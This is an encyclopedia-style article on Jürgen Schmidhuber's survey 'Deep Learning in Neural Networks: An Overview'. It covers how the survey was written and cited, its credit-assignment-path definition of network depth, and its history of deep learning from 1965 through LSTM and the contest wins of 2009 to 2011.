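# Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey "Deep Learning in Neural Networks: An Overview"

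## What the survey is, how it was written and how often it is cited

*Deep Learning in Neural Networks: An Overview* is a history of deep learning by the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, programs that loosely resemble nerve tissue, to solve problems through many successive stages of computation. Schmidhuber posted the survey as a preprint on 30 April 2014, revised it three times by October, and published it in the journal *Neural Networks* in January 2015. The last preprint is 88 pages long and lists 888 works. He aimed to define how "deep" a learning problem is and to establish who deserves credit for the field's ideas.

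Schmidhuber took part in some of the events his survey describes. He worked at IDSIA, an AI laboratory near Lugano, Switzerland, with ties to the city's university. His group had developed Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a type of neural network for speech, handwriting and other sequences. By his own count, the group won eight international pattern recognition contests between 2009 and 2012.

Contests of this kind explain much of the demand for a history of the field. Deep networks had recently beaten other methods at reading handwriting, recognising traffic signs and finding dividing cells in images of breast tissue, and companies were hiring people who could build them. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 ++ Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, dated the expression "deep learning" to only around 2006. People who came to the field through these contests could easily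 have missed that the training method behind most of the winners was more than forty years old, and that the best image-recognition networks had a layout dating from 1979.

### Neural networks in brief

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. A unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function $f$ to the sum. Unit $t$ therefore puts out

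$$x_t = f(net_t), \qquad net_t = \sum_k w_{kt}\,x_k,$$

where $w_{kt}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $k$ to unit $t$. The function $f$ is usually a curve or has a kink in it. If it were a straight line everywhere, a stack of many layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not.

Units are usually arranged in layers. An input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. One or more hidden layers transform the data, and an output layer gives the result, such as a score for each of ten digits. Learning means finding weights that produce the desired outputs.

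Backpropagation is the standard way of doing so. It computes, from the output backwards, how much each weight contributed to the error. The smallest possible case has one input, one hidden unit and one output in a row, with $f$ left out for simplicity. If the input is 2, the first weight 0.5 and the second weight 3, the hidden unit has the value 1 and the output is 3. If the right answer is 2, the output is too high by 1. The second weight acted on a hidden value of 1, so its contribution is 1 × 1 = 1. The first weight acted on an input of 2, and the second weight then tripled its effect, so its contribution is 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. Lowering each weight by a hundredth of its contribution gives 0.44 and 2.99, and the output falls from 3 to about 2.63. Training repeats this process many times on many examples.

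The general rule has the same form. Every unit gets an error signal

$$\delta_t = f'(net_t)\Big[(x_t - d_t) + \sum_j w_{tj}\,\delta_j\Big],$$

in which $d_t$ is the target value, $f'$ is the slope of $f$, and the sum covers all units $j$ that unit $t$ feeds. A hidden unit has no target of its own, so for it the first term drops out. The weight from $k$ to $t$ then changes in proportion to $-x_k\delta_t$. The economy of the procedure lies in the reuse of the $\delta$ values: one backward pass costs about as much as one forward pass, however many weights there are. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate forward pass for each.

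In a feedforward network, signals travel from input to output without looping back. A recurrent network has loops that carry information from one time step to the next, giving it a memory. Backpropagation can handle these loops by unrolling them in time, which turns a recurrent network reading a thousand-step sequence into a thousand-layer network whose layers all share the same weights. This is why Schmidhuber regards recurrent networks as in a sense the deepest of all.

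Researchers also classify learning by the kind of feedback available. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no answers, and a network may instead learn to predict the next item in a sequence or to compress an image into fewer numbers from which it can be rebuilt. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives only occasional rewards or penalties, possibly long after the actions that led to them.

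### From a web page to 888 references

The survey had a shorter and more personal forerunner, the timeline in which Schmidhuber discussed the name of the field. He put a draft on a website on 20 September 2013 and revised it over the next three months as experts sent suggestions. He called this an experiment in "rapid massive open online peer review". The resulting version, dated 20 December, opens with an account of his own recurrent system of 1991 and continues with fourteen dated entries. The entry for 1962, on the discovery of certain cells in the visual cortex, mentions in brackets that he was conceived that year. Schmidhuber thanked several people who had a stake in how the timeline credited their work, among them Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos for backpropagation and Kunihiko Fukushima for the image networks of 1979. He also thanked Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio,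 who in May 2015 published a rival overview, "Deep learning", in *Nature* (from here on, the Nature review). He was thanking them all for comments, which does not show that any of them agreed with the result.

The survey reuses much of the timeline's wording but extends its history at both ends and adds to the middle. It begins in the 1940s instead of 1962 and looks back to the statistics of the early 1800s. A new entry for 1965 covers the multilayer networks of the Soviet researchers Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa. This gives them a claim to the earliest deep network, fourteen years before Fukushima's, which is the earliest in the timeline.

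According to the survey's web page (Schmidhuber, 2015), Schmidhuber again worked in public, circulating drafts between 16 April and 8 October 2014 on Google+ and on mailing lists for neural networks, machine learning, computational neuroscience, genetic programming, reinforcement learning and image analysis. In a message to computational neuroscientists on 15 May, Schmidhuber (2014) described the draft as mostly references, "about 800 entries so far", and said that important ones were still missing. He asked readers to send him additions with a short explanation and, if possible, a link to the paper so that he could check it. A day later, Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning Overview*, sent the same draft to the reinforcement learning list and noted that it also touched on that subject.

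In both messages he called himself "obsessed with credit assignment", a play on words. In machine learning, credit assignment means working out which adjustable parts of a system were responsible for a success or failure, as backpropagation does for weights. Schmidhuber also applies the term to scientists and their publications.

By 28 May the list had passed 850 entries, and Schmidhuber released the source text and the complete bibliography file along with the new version. A third version followed on 2 July, and a fourth, with 888 references on 88 pages, on 8 October. Schmidhuber evidently liked the number 888, since the bibliography file on his web page is 888 kilobytes long and the ready-made citation for the survey has the label "888".

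This process only partly amounted to peer review. Anyone could read the drafts, and hundreds of specialists could object to the treatment of their own work, but their replies were not public. Schmidhuber asked the neuroscientists, in capital letters, to write only to him and not to the whole list. He alone decided which corrections to accept, and the finished text does not show which ones he rejected. The procedure was well suited to finding forgotten papers but less suited to settling disputes about how much a given paper mattered, because the people in dispute did not see each other's arguments.

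The journal invited *Deep learning in neural networks* (2015) and published it online on 13 October 2014, five days after the fourth preprint. The print version appeared in January 2015, in volume 61, pages 85 to 117.

Schmidhuber writes in the preface that he started from recent results in deep learning and traced their ideas back through the past half century and beyond, often by following citations of citations. He observes that many authors did not cite their predecessors, so he also searched more widely and consulted experts on neural networks. He concedes that his choice of experts may have led him to miss important work, and that he knew his own group's work best. He describes the text as a snapshot of an ongoing process.

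### How the text is built

The programmer Adrian Colyer, who summarised a research paper every working day on a blog, covered the survey in a post titled *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Colyer, 2016). He counted 35 pages of main text and 53 pages of references, and estimated that reading everything in the references would take him about four and a half years at just over 200 papers a year.

The 35 pages begin with a short formal part. Schmidhuber writes the activity of any network as one sequence of events, with each activation of a unit in a recurrent network counted as a new event. This notation lets one short backpropagation algorithm cover both feedforward and recurrent networks. He then defines the credit assignment path, a chain of possibly causal links between events, and uses it to measure depth.

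The survey then describes five themes that recur throughout the history. The first is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the solutions of smaller ones. Backpropagation is an example because it reuses error signals. The second is the use of unsupervised learning to turn raw data, such as video or speech, into a more compact code that helps the other kinds of learning. The third is the idea that successive layers build increasingly abstract descriptions of the data. The fourth is the principle that the simplest solution that fits the data should be preferred. Strictly, a solution's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that computes it. The fifth is hardware. Graphics cards, which the video game market has made cheap, can speed up the training of networks by a factor of 50 or more.

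The largest part of the survey is a history of supervised and unsupervised learning in 26 subsections. Twenty-two have a date in the heading, and fourteen of those cover work from before 2006, the year many newer accounts begin. The four undated subsections discuss the most successful techniques as of 2014, recent refinements, lessons for neuroscience, and networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, as nerve cells do. A shorter part covers reinforcement learning in eight subsections. It includes methods that do not use backpropagation, such as evolving the weights by trial and selection, or searching for a short program that generates the weights of a large network.

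The headings read like a chronicle, but dense cross-references link the entries. The entry on a stack of unsupervised networks from 1987 refers to similar stacks from 2006, and the later entry refers back. Schmidhuber makes much of his case about credit through these links. To show that a celebrated idea had a precursor, he usually places the two side by side and writes "compare" rather than arguing the point at length.

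Some of the prose mostly lists names and dates. One sentence on minimising errors by gradient descent, the general method that includes backpropagation, contains twelve citations, from Leibniz in 1684 to a 1969 paper on circuit design. The survey gives a full algorithm for backpropagation but only half a line to many other methods. This makes it hard to read as a first introduction but very useful as an index. A researcher who suspects that an idea is older than is commonly thought can look up the topic and find a dozen papers to check. The entries often don't show how much later authors took from earlier ones, or whether they had read them at all.

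### Citations

The survey is one of the most cited works on deep learning, with well over ten thousand citations on Google Scholar. The *Nature* review, which is much shorter at nine pages and written for a much wider readership, has many more. In 2025, *Nature* used five databases to rank the most cited papers of the twenty-first century, and the review came 16th, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came seventh. The 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, came eighth.

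*Nature* consulted several databases, which count citations differently. Google Scholar includes citations from almost anything scholarly on the web, including theses, preprints and reports. Web of Science covers only a selected set of journals, books and conference proceedings, so its counts are lower. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar build their records automatically from large collections of papers, and their totals depend on how well the software matches each reference to the right work. Matching is harder for this survey because it exists as a 2014 preprint and a 2015 article with the same title, and an index that keeps a separate record for each will split the count.

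The totals also don't show why researchers cited the survey. Some need its definition of depth or its account of who did what. Others need a respectable reference for the words "deep learning" in an opening sentence, and a work with this title and scope serves that purpose whether or not they have read much of its history. A high count is therefore good evidence that researchers know the survey exists, but much weaker evidence that they have accepted its version of the history.

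## Credit assignment paths and the meaning of depth

Schmidhuber's measure of depth starts from the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised in the early 1960s. If a program loses a chess game after forty moves, each of which depended on thousands of adjustable numbers, it is hard to tell which numbers caused the loss. The problem is easiest when a number affects the result directly. When its effect passes through many intermediate steps, any of them can weaken or reverse it. Schmidhuber defines depth as a count of these steps.

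### From events to problem depth

Schmidhuber builds the definition from events. An event is a single number that arises while a network runs, either an input to the network or the output of one unit at one moment. Two events have a direct causal link if the network's layout lets the earlier one feed directly into the later one. Schmidhuber calls these links "potential" because they depend only on the layout, so a link with a weight of zero still counts.

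A credit assignment path, or CAP, is a chain of these links. Its depth depends on the position of the first link whose weight learning can change. If that link runs from $k$ to $t$ in the chain $(\ldots, k, t, \ldots, q)$, the depth is the number of events in $(t, \ldots, q)$. A chain with no such link has depth 0.

In a feedforward network with two hidden layers, a chain from input to output has four events, $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$. If all weights are adjustable, the first adjustable link runs from $x_1$ to $x_2$. The depth is the number of events from $x_2$ onward, which is 3. If the first set of weights is frozen, so that learning cannot change it, the first adjustable link runs from $x_2$ to $x_3$ and the depth falls to 2. Freezing only the middle set leaves the depth at 3, because the chain still begins with an adjustable link.

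In a footnote, Schmidhuber mentions counting only adjustable links as an alternative, which would give a depth of 2 when the middle set is frozen. His own choice makes sense for backpropagation, because the error signal for the first set of weights must pass back through the middle links whether or not learning can change them, and it can shrink there just as much.

Loops make the chains longer. Suppose a recurrent network has one hidden layer, receives its input at step 1 and produces its output after step 100. The chain then contains the input, 100 hidden events and the output, and its depth is 101. The network uses the same few weights at every step, but depth is measured in events rather than weights. Some researchers leave most of the weights in a recurrent network at their initial random values and train only those that lead to the output. The chain is as long as before, but only its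 last link is adjustable, so the depth is 1.

Schmidhuber defines a solution as a set of weights with which the network passes some test of success, such as a total error below a given limit. Its depth is that of its deepest credit assignment path, and the depth of a problem is the smallest depth of any solution that the given network layout allows. For example, if a recurrent network can answer at any step, one set of weights might solve a problem after 5 steps and another after 50. The solution depths are 6 and 51, and the problem depth is 6 unless there is a shallower solution.

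The name "problem depth" is slightly misleading, because the number depends on the network at least as much as on the task. In a feedforward network with a fixed layout and all weights adjustable, every solution has the same depth, because a zero weight does not remove a link. Telling two kinds of flower apart therefore has a problem depth of 3 for a network with two hidden layers and 1 for a network with none, even if both do it perfectly.

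### Time lags, difficulty and layers

A shallow network can sometimes handle a long delay between cause and effect. Suppose a network has to decide whether the first and last of 1,000 symbols match. A recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time needs a chain of about 1,000 events to carry the first symbol to the end. A feedforward network with 1,000 inputs and one hidden layer receives the whole sequence at once, and its depth is 2. However, its input window is fixed, so a sequence of 1,001 symbols does not fit.

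Deep problems can also be easy. In 1996, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried random weights in recurrent networks until a set happened to work. This solved some simple but deep test problems faster than the learning methods that researchers had been testing on them. If enough sets of weights solve a problem, random guessing can find one without tracing errors back through hundreds of events. A network may also learn a short version of a task and then handle longer versions with the same weights.

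Shallow problems can still be very hard. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding weights that fit a given set of examples exactly is NP-complete, even for a network of only three units. NP-complete problems are among the hardest of those whose solutions can be checked quickly.

In an ordinary feedforward network with all weights adjustable, depth equals the number of layers after the input, but people count layers differently. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Benefits of depth*, list AlexNet, the 2012 image network, with eight layers, which are those with adjustable weights. AlexNet also has three pooling layers, which have no weights to learn and output only the largest value from each small patch. Their outputs are events too, so AlexNet's CAP depth is at least 11.

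### Depth without learning

Bengio's *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (2009) had already defined depth without reference to learning. It represents a computation as a graph in which each node performs one operation, and defines depth as the length of the longest path from an input to an output. The depth therefore depends on what counts as one operation. If the basic operations are multiplication, addition and sine, $x \sin(ax+b)$ has depth 4: multiply $x$ by $a$, add $b$, take the sine, and multiply by $x$. If a whole artificial neuron counts as one operation, a neural network's depth is its number of layers.

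The choice can matter even for simple models. Logistic regression, which combines several inputs into a probability, has depth 1 if the whole formula counts as one step, and depth 3 if multiplying, adding and converting the sum to a probability count as separate steps. Researchers who build probabilistic models sometimes count levels of concepts instead of operations. A model with one level for eyes and one for faces has depth 2 by that count, even if the program goes back and forth between them many times, using a likely face to find an eye it missed at first.

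Bengio wanted to know what a network can compute with a reasonable number of units. One of his examples is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. For 32 bits, combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes 31 small operations in five rounds. A circuit with two layers of logic gates needs more than two billion gates, because it has to list half of all possible strings one by one. Bengio acknowledges that such theorems apply to particular kinds of circuit and do not prove that recognising a face requires a deep network.

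For ordinary feedforward networks with neurons as the basic steps, the longest path and the CAP depth are equal. They can differ widely once some weights are frozen:

| Network | CAP depth | Adjustable links only | Longest path from input to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, all weights adjustable | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two hidden layers, first set of weights frozen | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Two hidden layers, middle set frozen | 3 | 2 | 3 |
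| Recurrent, 100 steps, only output weights adjustable | 1 | 1 | 101 |

The depth of 101 is useful for judging how much computation the recurrent network can carry out, but the depth of 1 is more useful to someone training it, because fitting the output weights is no harder than in a network without hidden layers.

### Actions and their consequences

In supervised learning, all the links of a CAP lie inside the network. In reinforcement learning, a program's actions also change its surroundings and therefore what it perceives later, so Schmidhuber adds a link from every output to every later input. A robot that turns left at step 1 may notice the consequences at step 2 or step 500. Learning cannot change these links. Backpropagation normally cannot pass through them either, because the program has no formula for how its actions affect its later perceptions.

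One remedy is to train a second network to predict what the robot will perceive after each action, freeze its weights, and use it in place of the world. Error signals can then pass back through the predictions to the controller, the network that chooses the actions. Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow used this method in 1989 to teach a network to back up a model truck.

However, the chains become long. If both networks have one hidden layer, each cycle adds four events: a hidden event in the controller, an action, a hidden event in the predictor, and a predicted perception. Ten cycles give a depth of 40. Counting only adjustable links would give 20, and Schmidhuber cites this kind of system in his footnote as one where the choice between the two counts matters.

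Such long chains are unnecessary if the current input contains everything the program needs to choose well, as a robot's position in a familiar maze does. The program can then learn a value for each position, equal to the immediate reward plus the value of the next position:

$$V(x_t) = r_t + V(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the input that follows $x_t$. Suppose the exit brings a reward of 1 and every other position on the route brings nothing. The exit has the value 1, the position before it 0 + 1 = 1, and so on back to the start. Each calculation involves only two neighbouring positions, so the relevant CAPs are no deeper than the network itself. If the robot also has to remember things that it can no longer see, it generally needs a recurrent network, and the chains may become long again.

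Direct search, such as evolving the weights by trial and selection, avoids the chains because it does not require working out which weight at which moment led to the reward. Each trial takes longer when the reward comes after 1,000 steps instead of 10, but there is no error signal to fade on the way back. However, the search becomes harder as the number of weights grows. Schmidhuber reports that some of these methods can handle hundreds or thousands of weights, but not millions.

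### Where "deep" begins

Schmidhuber asked other experts at what depth shallow learning ends and deep learning begins, and got no conclusive answer. He leaves the border undefined but stipulates, for the survey, that problems of depth greater than 10 require "very deep learning". He gives no reason for choosing 10.

AlexNet, with a depth of at least 11, only just passes this mark. Later image networks were deeper. Fleuret lists 16 layers for VGG16, from 2014, and up to 152 for ResNet, from 2015. The depth measure doesn't capture the effect of ResNet's shortcut connections, which let signals skip layers. These make many of its chains short, so the network is easier to train, but removing them would leave its depth unchanged because only the deepest CAP counts.

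The survey uses CAP depth less than the concept's prominent place near the beginning suggests. Schmidhuber orders the history by date and gives CAP depths for only about half a dozen systems. The earliest networks have depth 1, and a 1990 network for handwritten digits has depth 5. A 2003 contest winner has depth 3, which he calls "rather shallow". The highest figure is 1200, for an experiment with his own 1991 system. He gives no CAP depths for the image networks that won contests in 2011 and 2012.

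Some systems that Schmidhuber calls deep do not easily fit his definition. Ivakhnenko and Lapa, whom he credits with perhaps the first deep networks, trained one layer at a time and kept the earlier layers fixed. On a strict reading, the CAP depth was therefore never more than 1, even in a network with eight layers. Fukushima set the weights of his 1979 image network by local rules or by hand. Schmidhuber concedes that Fukushima was not, in that sense, concerned with the problem of deep learning, but calls the network deep because of its layout. In these cases Schmidhuber is in effect counting layers, as Bengio does.

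CAPs are more useful where Schmidhuber explains why a method works. Dynamic programming and unsupervised pre-training, for example, can both shorten the chains through which a program has to assign credit, though they look quite different. The survey also recounts many failed attempts to train recurrent networks on long sequences, and CAP depth helps explain these failures in a way that the number of layers doesn't.

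Since 2014, the notion has spread mainly through summaries and reference works. Colyer repeated the definitions on his blog in 2016, except that his CAPs start at an input, whereas Schmidhuber's can start at any event. Online encyclopedias also include the claim that most researchers require a CAP depth of more than two for deep learning. The survey contains no such threshold, and Schmidhuber describes depth 3, which would count as deep by that standard, as "rather shallow". The number may come from a theorem, cited in the survey, that a network with one hidden layer, and therefore a depth of 2, can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units.

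As of 2026, CAP depth has not become a standard measure. Researchers usually give the number of layers, and some have devised separate measures for recurrent networks. In *Architectural Complexity Measures of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues distinguish recurrent depth, which reflects the complexity of the computation over time, from feedforward depth, which reflects the complexity between an input and a nearby output. CAP depth combines both in one number that grows with the length of the sequence, so a simple network processing a long text can have a greater CAP depth than a complex one processing a short text.

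## The history the survey tells, before and after 2006

The name "deep learning" caught on around 2006, but Schmidhuber dates the first deep networks to 1965 and says explicit research on how to train them began in 1991. By the early 1990s, researchers had worked out most parts of the image networks that would win contests two decades later, but they still had no reliable way to train many layers at once.

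### Building blocks, 1965 to 1992

Ivakhnenko and Lapa's networks grew one layer at a time. Each unit took only two inputs, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and typically computed a second-degree polynomial:

$$y = a_0 + a_1x_i + a_2x_j + a_3x_ix_j + a_4x_i^2 + a_5x_j^2.$$

*Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems* (Ivakhnenko, 1971) compares the procedure to plant breeding. The program tries every pair of inputs and finds the six coefficients for each pair by least squares, the standard way of fitting a curve to data. It then tests each resulting unit on separate data, keeps the best ones, and feeds their outputs to the next layer. The error on the separate data also shows when further layers stop helping.

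Ivakhnenko's main example was a model of the British economy with only 13 data points, ten for fitting and three for testing. Fourteen inputs gave 91 pairs, and the program kept the best 14 units in each layer. The test error reached its first minimum, 2.71%, in the sixth layer, where the polynomial has degree $2^6 = 64$. Schmidhuber cites the same paper for a network with eight layers. The 2.71% is weak evidence, because the program had used the same three points to choose among hundreds of units. Ivakhnenko's forecast for 1969 was a fairer test. The model predicted 0.698 for an economic index that turned out to be 0.691. A plain trend curve was slightly closer, at 0.686. The network correctly placed the index above the trend but overshot. Researchers still follow his procedure of using separate data to decide how large a model should be.

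Fukushima designed the Neocognitron of 1979 to recognise a shape wherever it appears in an image. It slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image and records the response at each position. A 5 by 5 pixel filter has 25 weights however large the image, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 100 by 100 image needs 10,000. The next layer summarises each small neighbourhood of responses, so a slight shift in the shape makes little difference. Further layers repeat the two steps. Fukushima took the idea from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle, and others that still respond when the edge changes position.

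In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train all the layers of a convolutional network, as networks with sliding filters are now called, on labelled examples. The Neocognitron did not learn this way. Since the same filter acts at every position, the method adds up the error contributions from all positions and changes each shared weight once. The 1989 experiments used digits from postal codes. LeCun and others assembled MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, in the 1990s, although Schmidhuber writes that the 1989 work introduced it.

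The last major part was max-pooling, which the survey traces to the Cresceptron, a network that Juyang Weng and colleagues described in 1992. Fukushima had averaged the responses in each neighbourhood, but max-pooling keeps only the largest. If four neighbouring responses are 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is about 0.33 and the maximum is 0.7, so max-pooling preserves a strong match that averaging would weaken. Researchers first trained max-pooling networks with backpropagation in 2007.

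Schmidhuber has since revised some of these dates. On the web page *2011*, which marks the tenth anniversary of his group's contest-winning image network, Schmidhuber (2021) credits Alex Waibel with combining convolution and backpropagation for speech in 1987. He also credits a Japanese group led by Kouichi Yamaguchi with max-pooling for speech in 1990, and Weng with extending it to images.

In 1987, Dana Ballard tried a different approach, stacking autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their own input, usually through a narrow hidden layer that forces them to find a compact code. Ballard trained one autoencoder, used its codes as the input to a second, and so on. No stage needed labels, and each was shallow enough to train easily. In one experiment, a stack prepared this way learned a task faster than a single deep autoencoder. However, Schmidhuber notes that the task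 did not really require a deep network, so the experiment provides little evidence about the method's value on hard problems.

### Why the error signal vanished

Backpropagation works for any number of layers in principle, but by the late 1980s people who used it had found that extra hidden layers rarely helped. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, identified a major reason in his 1991 diploma thesis.

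At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the unit's function. The usual function at the time was the logistic curve, $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is $f(x)(1-f(x))$, which is never more than 0.25. If no weight is larger than 1, each layer therefore passes on at most a quarter of the signal along any one path. After ten layers, at most

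$$0.25^{10} \approx 0.00000095$$

of it remains, or about one millionth. The weights near the output still learn, but those near the input hardly change. In a recurrent network every time step counts as a layer, so a delay of 100 steps leaves less than one part in $10^{60}$.

Larger weights usually don't stop the signal from shrinking. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) point out in *Long Short-Term Memory* that a weight above 4 could in principle cancel the factor of 0.25. But a large weight usually also pushes the unit onto the flat part of its curve. If a unit's only input is 1 and the weight is 8, the slope is about 0.0003, and the signal shrinks to less than 0.3% of its size in a single step. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it enlarges the effects of recent and distant inputs alike.

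A real network has many paths from one unit to another, and their contributions may add up or cancel. For a network of $n$ units, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber prove that the signal must decay exponentially if every weight is smaller than $4/n$. If the factor at each step is 2 instead of 0.25, however, the signal grows about a thousandfold in ten steps, and the weights oscillate instead of settling.

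### Two remedies

Schmidhuber's 1991 system addressed the problem by shortening the chains. It was a stack of recurrent networks in which the lowest learned, without labels, to predict the next item in a sequence. Items it predicted correctly carried no new information, so it passed only the others up to the second network. That network learned to predict the next item it would receive, and passed the ones it got wrong to a third. No information was lost, but each level had fewer items to process than the one below.

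Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* describes a test that shows the benefit clearly. Each sequence starts with either x or y, continues with a fixed series of symbols, and ends with the symbol it started with. The network has to predict the last symbol. Once the lowest network has learned the fixed series, it fails to predict only the first and last symbols. These two symbols are therefore adjacent in the second network's input, even if a hundred symbols separate them in the original sequence.

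In a 1993 experiment, the stack handled sequences that required credit assignment paths of depth 1200. The code at the top was compact enough for ordinary supervised training to classify the sequences. Schmidhuber also found a way to merge the levels of the stack, by training the lower network to imitate the hidden units of the slower one above it. However, the approach depends on sequences being partly predictable. If the symbols in the middle are random, almost none of them can be predicted, so the higher levels have nothing to shorten.

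Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's second remedy, LSTM, keeps the long chain but stops the error signal from shrinking. Its central unit has a linear function of slope 1 and a connection to itself with a fixed weight of 1.0. Each step back in time multiplies the error by 1 × 1, so it is unchanged after a thousand steps. The factor has to be exactly 1, because 0.99 would leave about 0.004% of the error after a thousand steps, and 1.01 would multiply it by more than 20,000.

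A unit like this is hard to use on its own, because the same incoming weight has to let in the important input and keep out all the irrelevant ones that follow. LSTM therefore adds gates, units that put out a number between 0 and 1 and learn when to open and close. With an input gate $i$ and an output gate $o$, the stored value $s$ and the output $y$ are

$$s(t) = s(t-1) + i(t)\,g(net(t)), \qquad y(t) = o(t)\,h(s(t)),$$

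where $g$ and $h$ are fixed functions that limit the size of the numbers. If the input gate is at 0, the stored value stays as it is. If the output gate is at 0, the rest of the network doesn't notice it. The 1997 version let long-range errors travel only through these protected units and cut them off elsewhere. In 2000, Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate, which can reset the stored value once it is no longer needed.

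Hochreiter's results for the x-and-y test show how far apart the methods were:

| Method | Delay in steps | Successful runs | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning, best setting | 4 | 78% | 1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | no success after 5 million |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | no success after 5 million |
| Stack of 1991 | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
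| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

The first two methods are ordinary ways of training recurrent networks by gradient descent. LSTM did better than the stack, even though the fixed series in the middle suited the stack particularly well. In a harder version with random symbols in the middle, LSTM learned to bridge 1,000 steps after 49,000 training sequences.

Another test used strings of the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ, such as aabbcc, which contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. The network reads one symbol at a time and has to predict which symbols may come next, including the end of the string. A single wrong prediction counts as failure. Earlier recurrent networks trained on strings up to n = 10 reached n = 12 at best, and only in 8% of trials. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, trained LSTM on the same range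 and got correct predictions up to n = 1,000 (3,000 symbols) and beyond. The network had only two memory cells, which it generally used as counters. One counted up on every a and down on every b, and the other did the same for b and c.

Schmidhuber presents this as a result for LSTM itself, but it depended on training with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running summary of all earlier data when it adjusts the weights. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the current error. With gradient descent, the best network that Gers and colleagues trained up to n = 10 reached only n = 52, and the average was 28. With one setting of the filter, the average was 434 and the best result 2,743. With another setting, one network reached 10,000, the largest value they tested. Schmidhuber mentions the filter only for a later result with n up to 10 million. He also gives the number of training examples as 30,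 although only ten such strings exist up to n = 10. LSTM trained with gradient descent still learned to count far beyond its training examples. When Gers and colleagues trained it up to n = 40, it made no mistakes up to 500, the limit of that test.

### The place of 2006

Many accounts of deep learning begin with the deep belief networks that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues presented in 2006. Schmidhuber's survey covers these networks and the newer autoencoder stacks in a single subsection, and repeatedly refers back to the 1991 stack.

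A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, each with a layer of units for the data and a layer of hidden feature detectors. Connections run only between the two layers. Each machine learns, without labels, which patterns are likely to occur, and the activity of its hidden layer then serves as data for the next machine. Once the stack is complete, backpropagation adjusts all the weights using labelled examples. By then the weights already describe the data fairly well, so backpropagation has less to do than if it started from random values.

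The 2006 deep belief network resembles the 1991 system in that both train a stack level by level without labels and then add supervised learning. For both, there is a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, adding a level improves a bound on the number of bits needed to describe the data. Schmidhuber considers his stack more general because it handles sequences, whereas a deep belief network takes inputs of a fixed size. But the 2006 network achieved an error rate of 1.2% on MNIST, which other researchers could easily compare with their own results. Schmidhuber reports no result on such a widely used benchmark for the 1991 stack, which may help explain why it drew less attention.

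He also argues that history repeated itself. In the 1990s, his group moved from a stack with unsupervised pre-training to LSTM, which needs none. After 2006, researchers who worked on feedforward networks also moved away from pre-training. An important step came in 2010, when Dan Cireșan and others in Schmidhuber's group set the digit record by training large standard networks on graphics cards, with no convolution or pre-training.

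| Year | Network | Distorted copies of training images | MNIST error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Standard | Yes | 0.7% |
| 2003 | Convolutional | Yes | 0.4% |
| 2006 | Deep belief network | No | 1.2% |
| 2010 | Standard, on graphics cards | Small shifts only | 0.95% |
| 2010 | Standard, on graphics cards | Yes | 0.35% |

Schmidhuber inferred that better use of hardware seemed to matter more than better algorithms. The standard networks of 2003 and 2010 support this, since the error halved while the basic method stayed the same. Yet the drop from 0.95% to 0.35% in 2010 came from training on distorted copies, which gave the network more varied examples. The convolutional network of 2003 had also come close to the later record without graphics cards, thanks to its layout.

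Faster hardware also only postpones the vanishing gradient problem, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that it is not a fundamental solution. He estimates that computers with graphics cards had a million times the power of desktop machines from the early 1990s. If a millionfold increase in training could make up for a millionfold loss of signal, networks could have about ten more layers under the assumptions above.

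### The contests of 2009 to 2013

Contests were better evidence than records on public benchmarks, because the organisers kept the test data secret. In 2009, stacks of LSTM networks from Schmidhuber's group won three competitions in recognising connected handwriting, in French, Arabic and Persian. Their training method, Connectionist Temporal Classification, needs only a line of handwriting and its transcription, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins and ends.

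The best-known result came from a 2011 contest in recognising traffic signs. In the online qualifying round, the group's convolutional networks had an error rate of 1.02%, against 1.03% for the runner-up and 1.19% for humans. The lead over the runner-up was too small to mean much, and teams could submit repeatedly in this round and so learn something about the test data. They could not do this in the final in August. According to Schmidhuber's anniversary page, the group's error rate in the final was 0.56%, against an average of 1.16% for humans and 1.69% for the next-best program, from LeCun's group. The winning entry averaged the outputs of a committee of networks.

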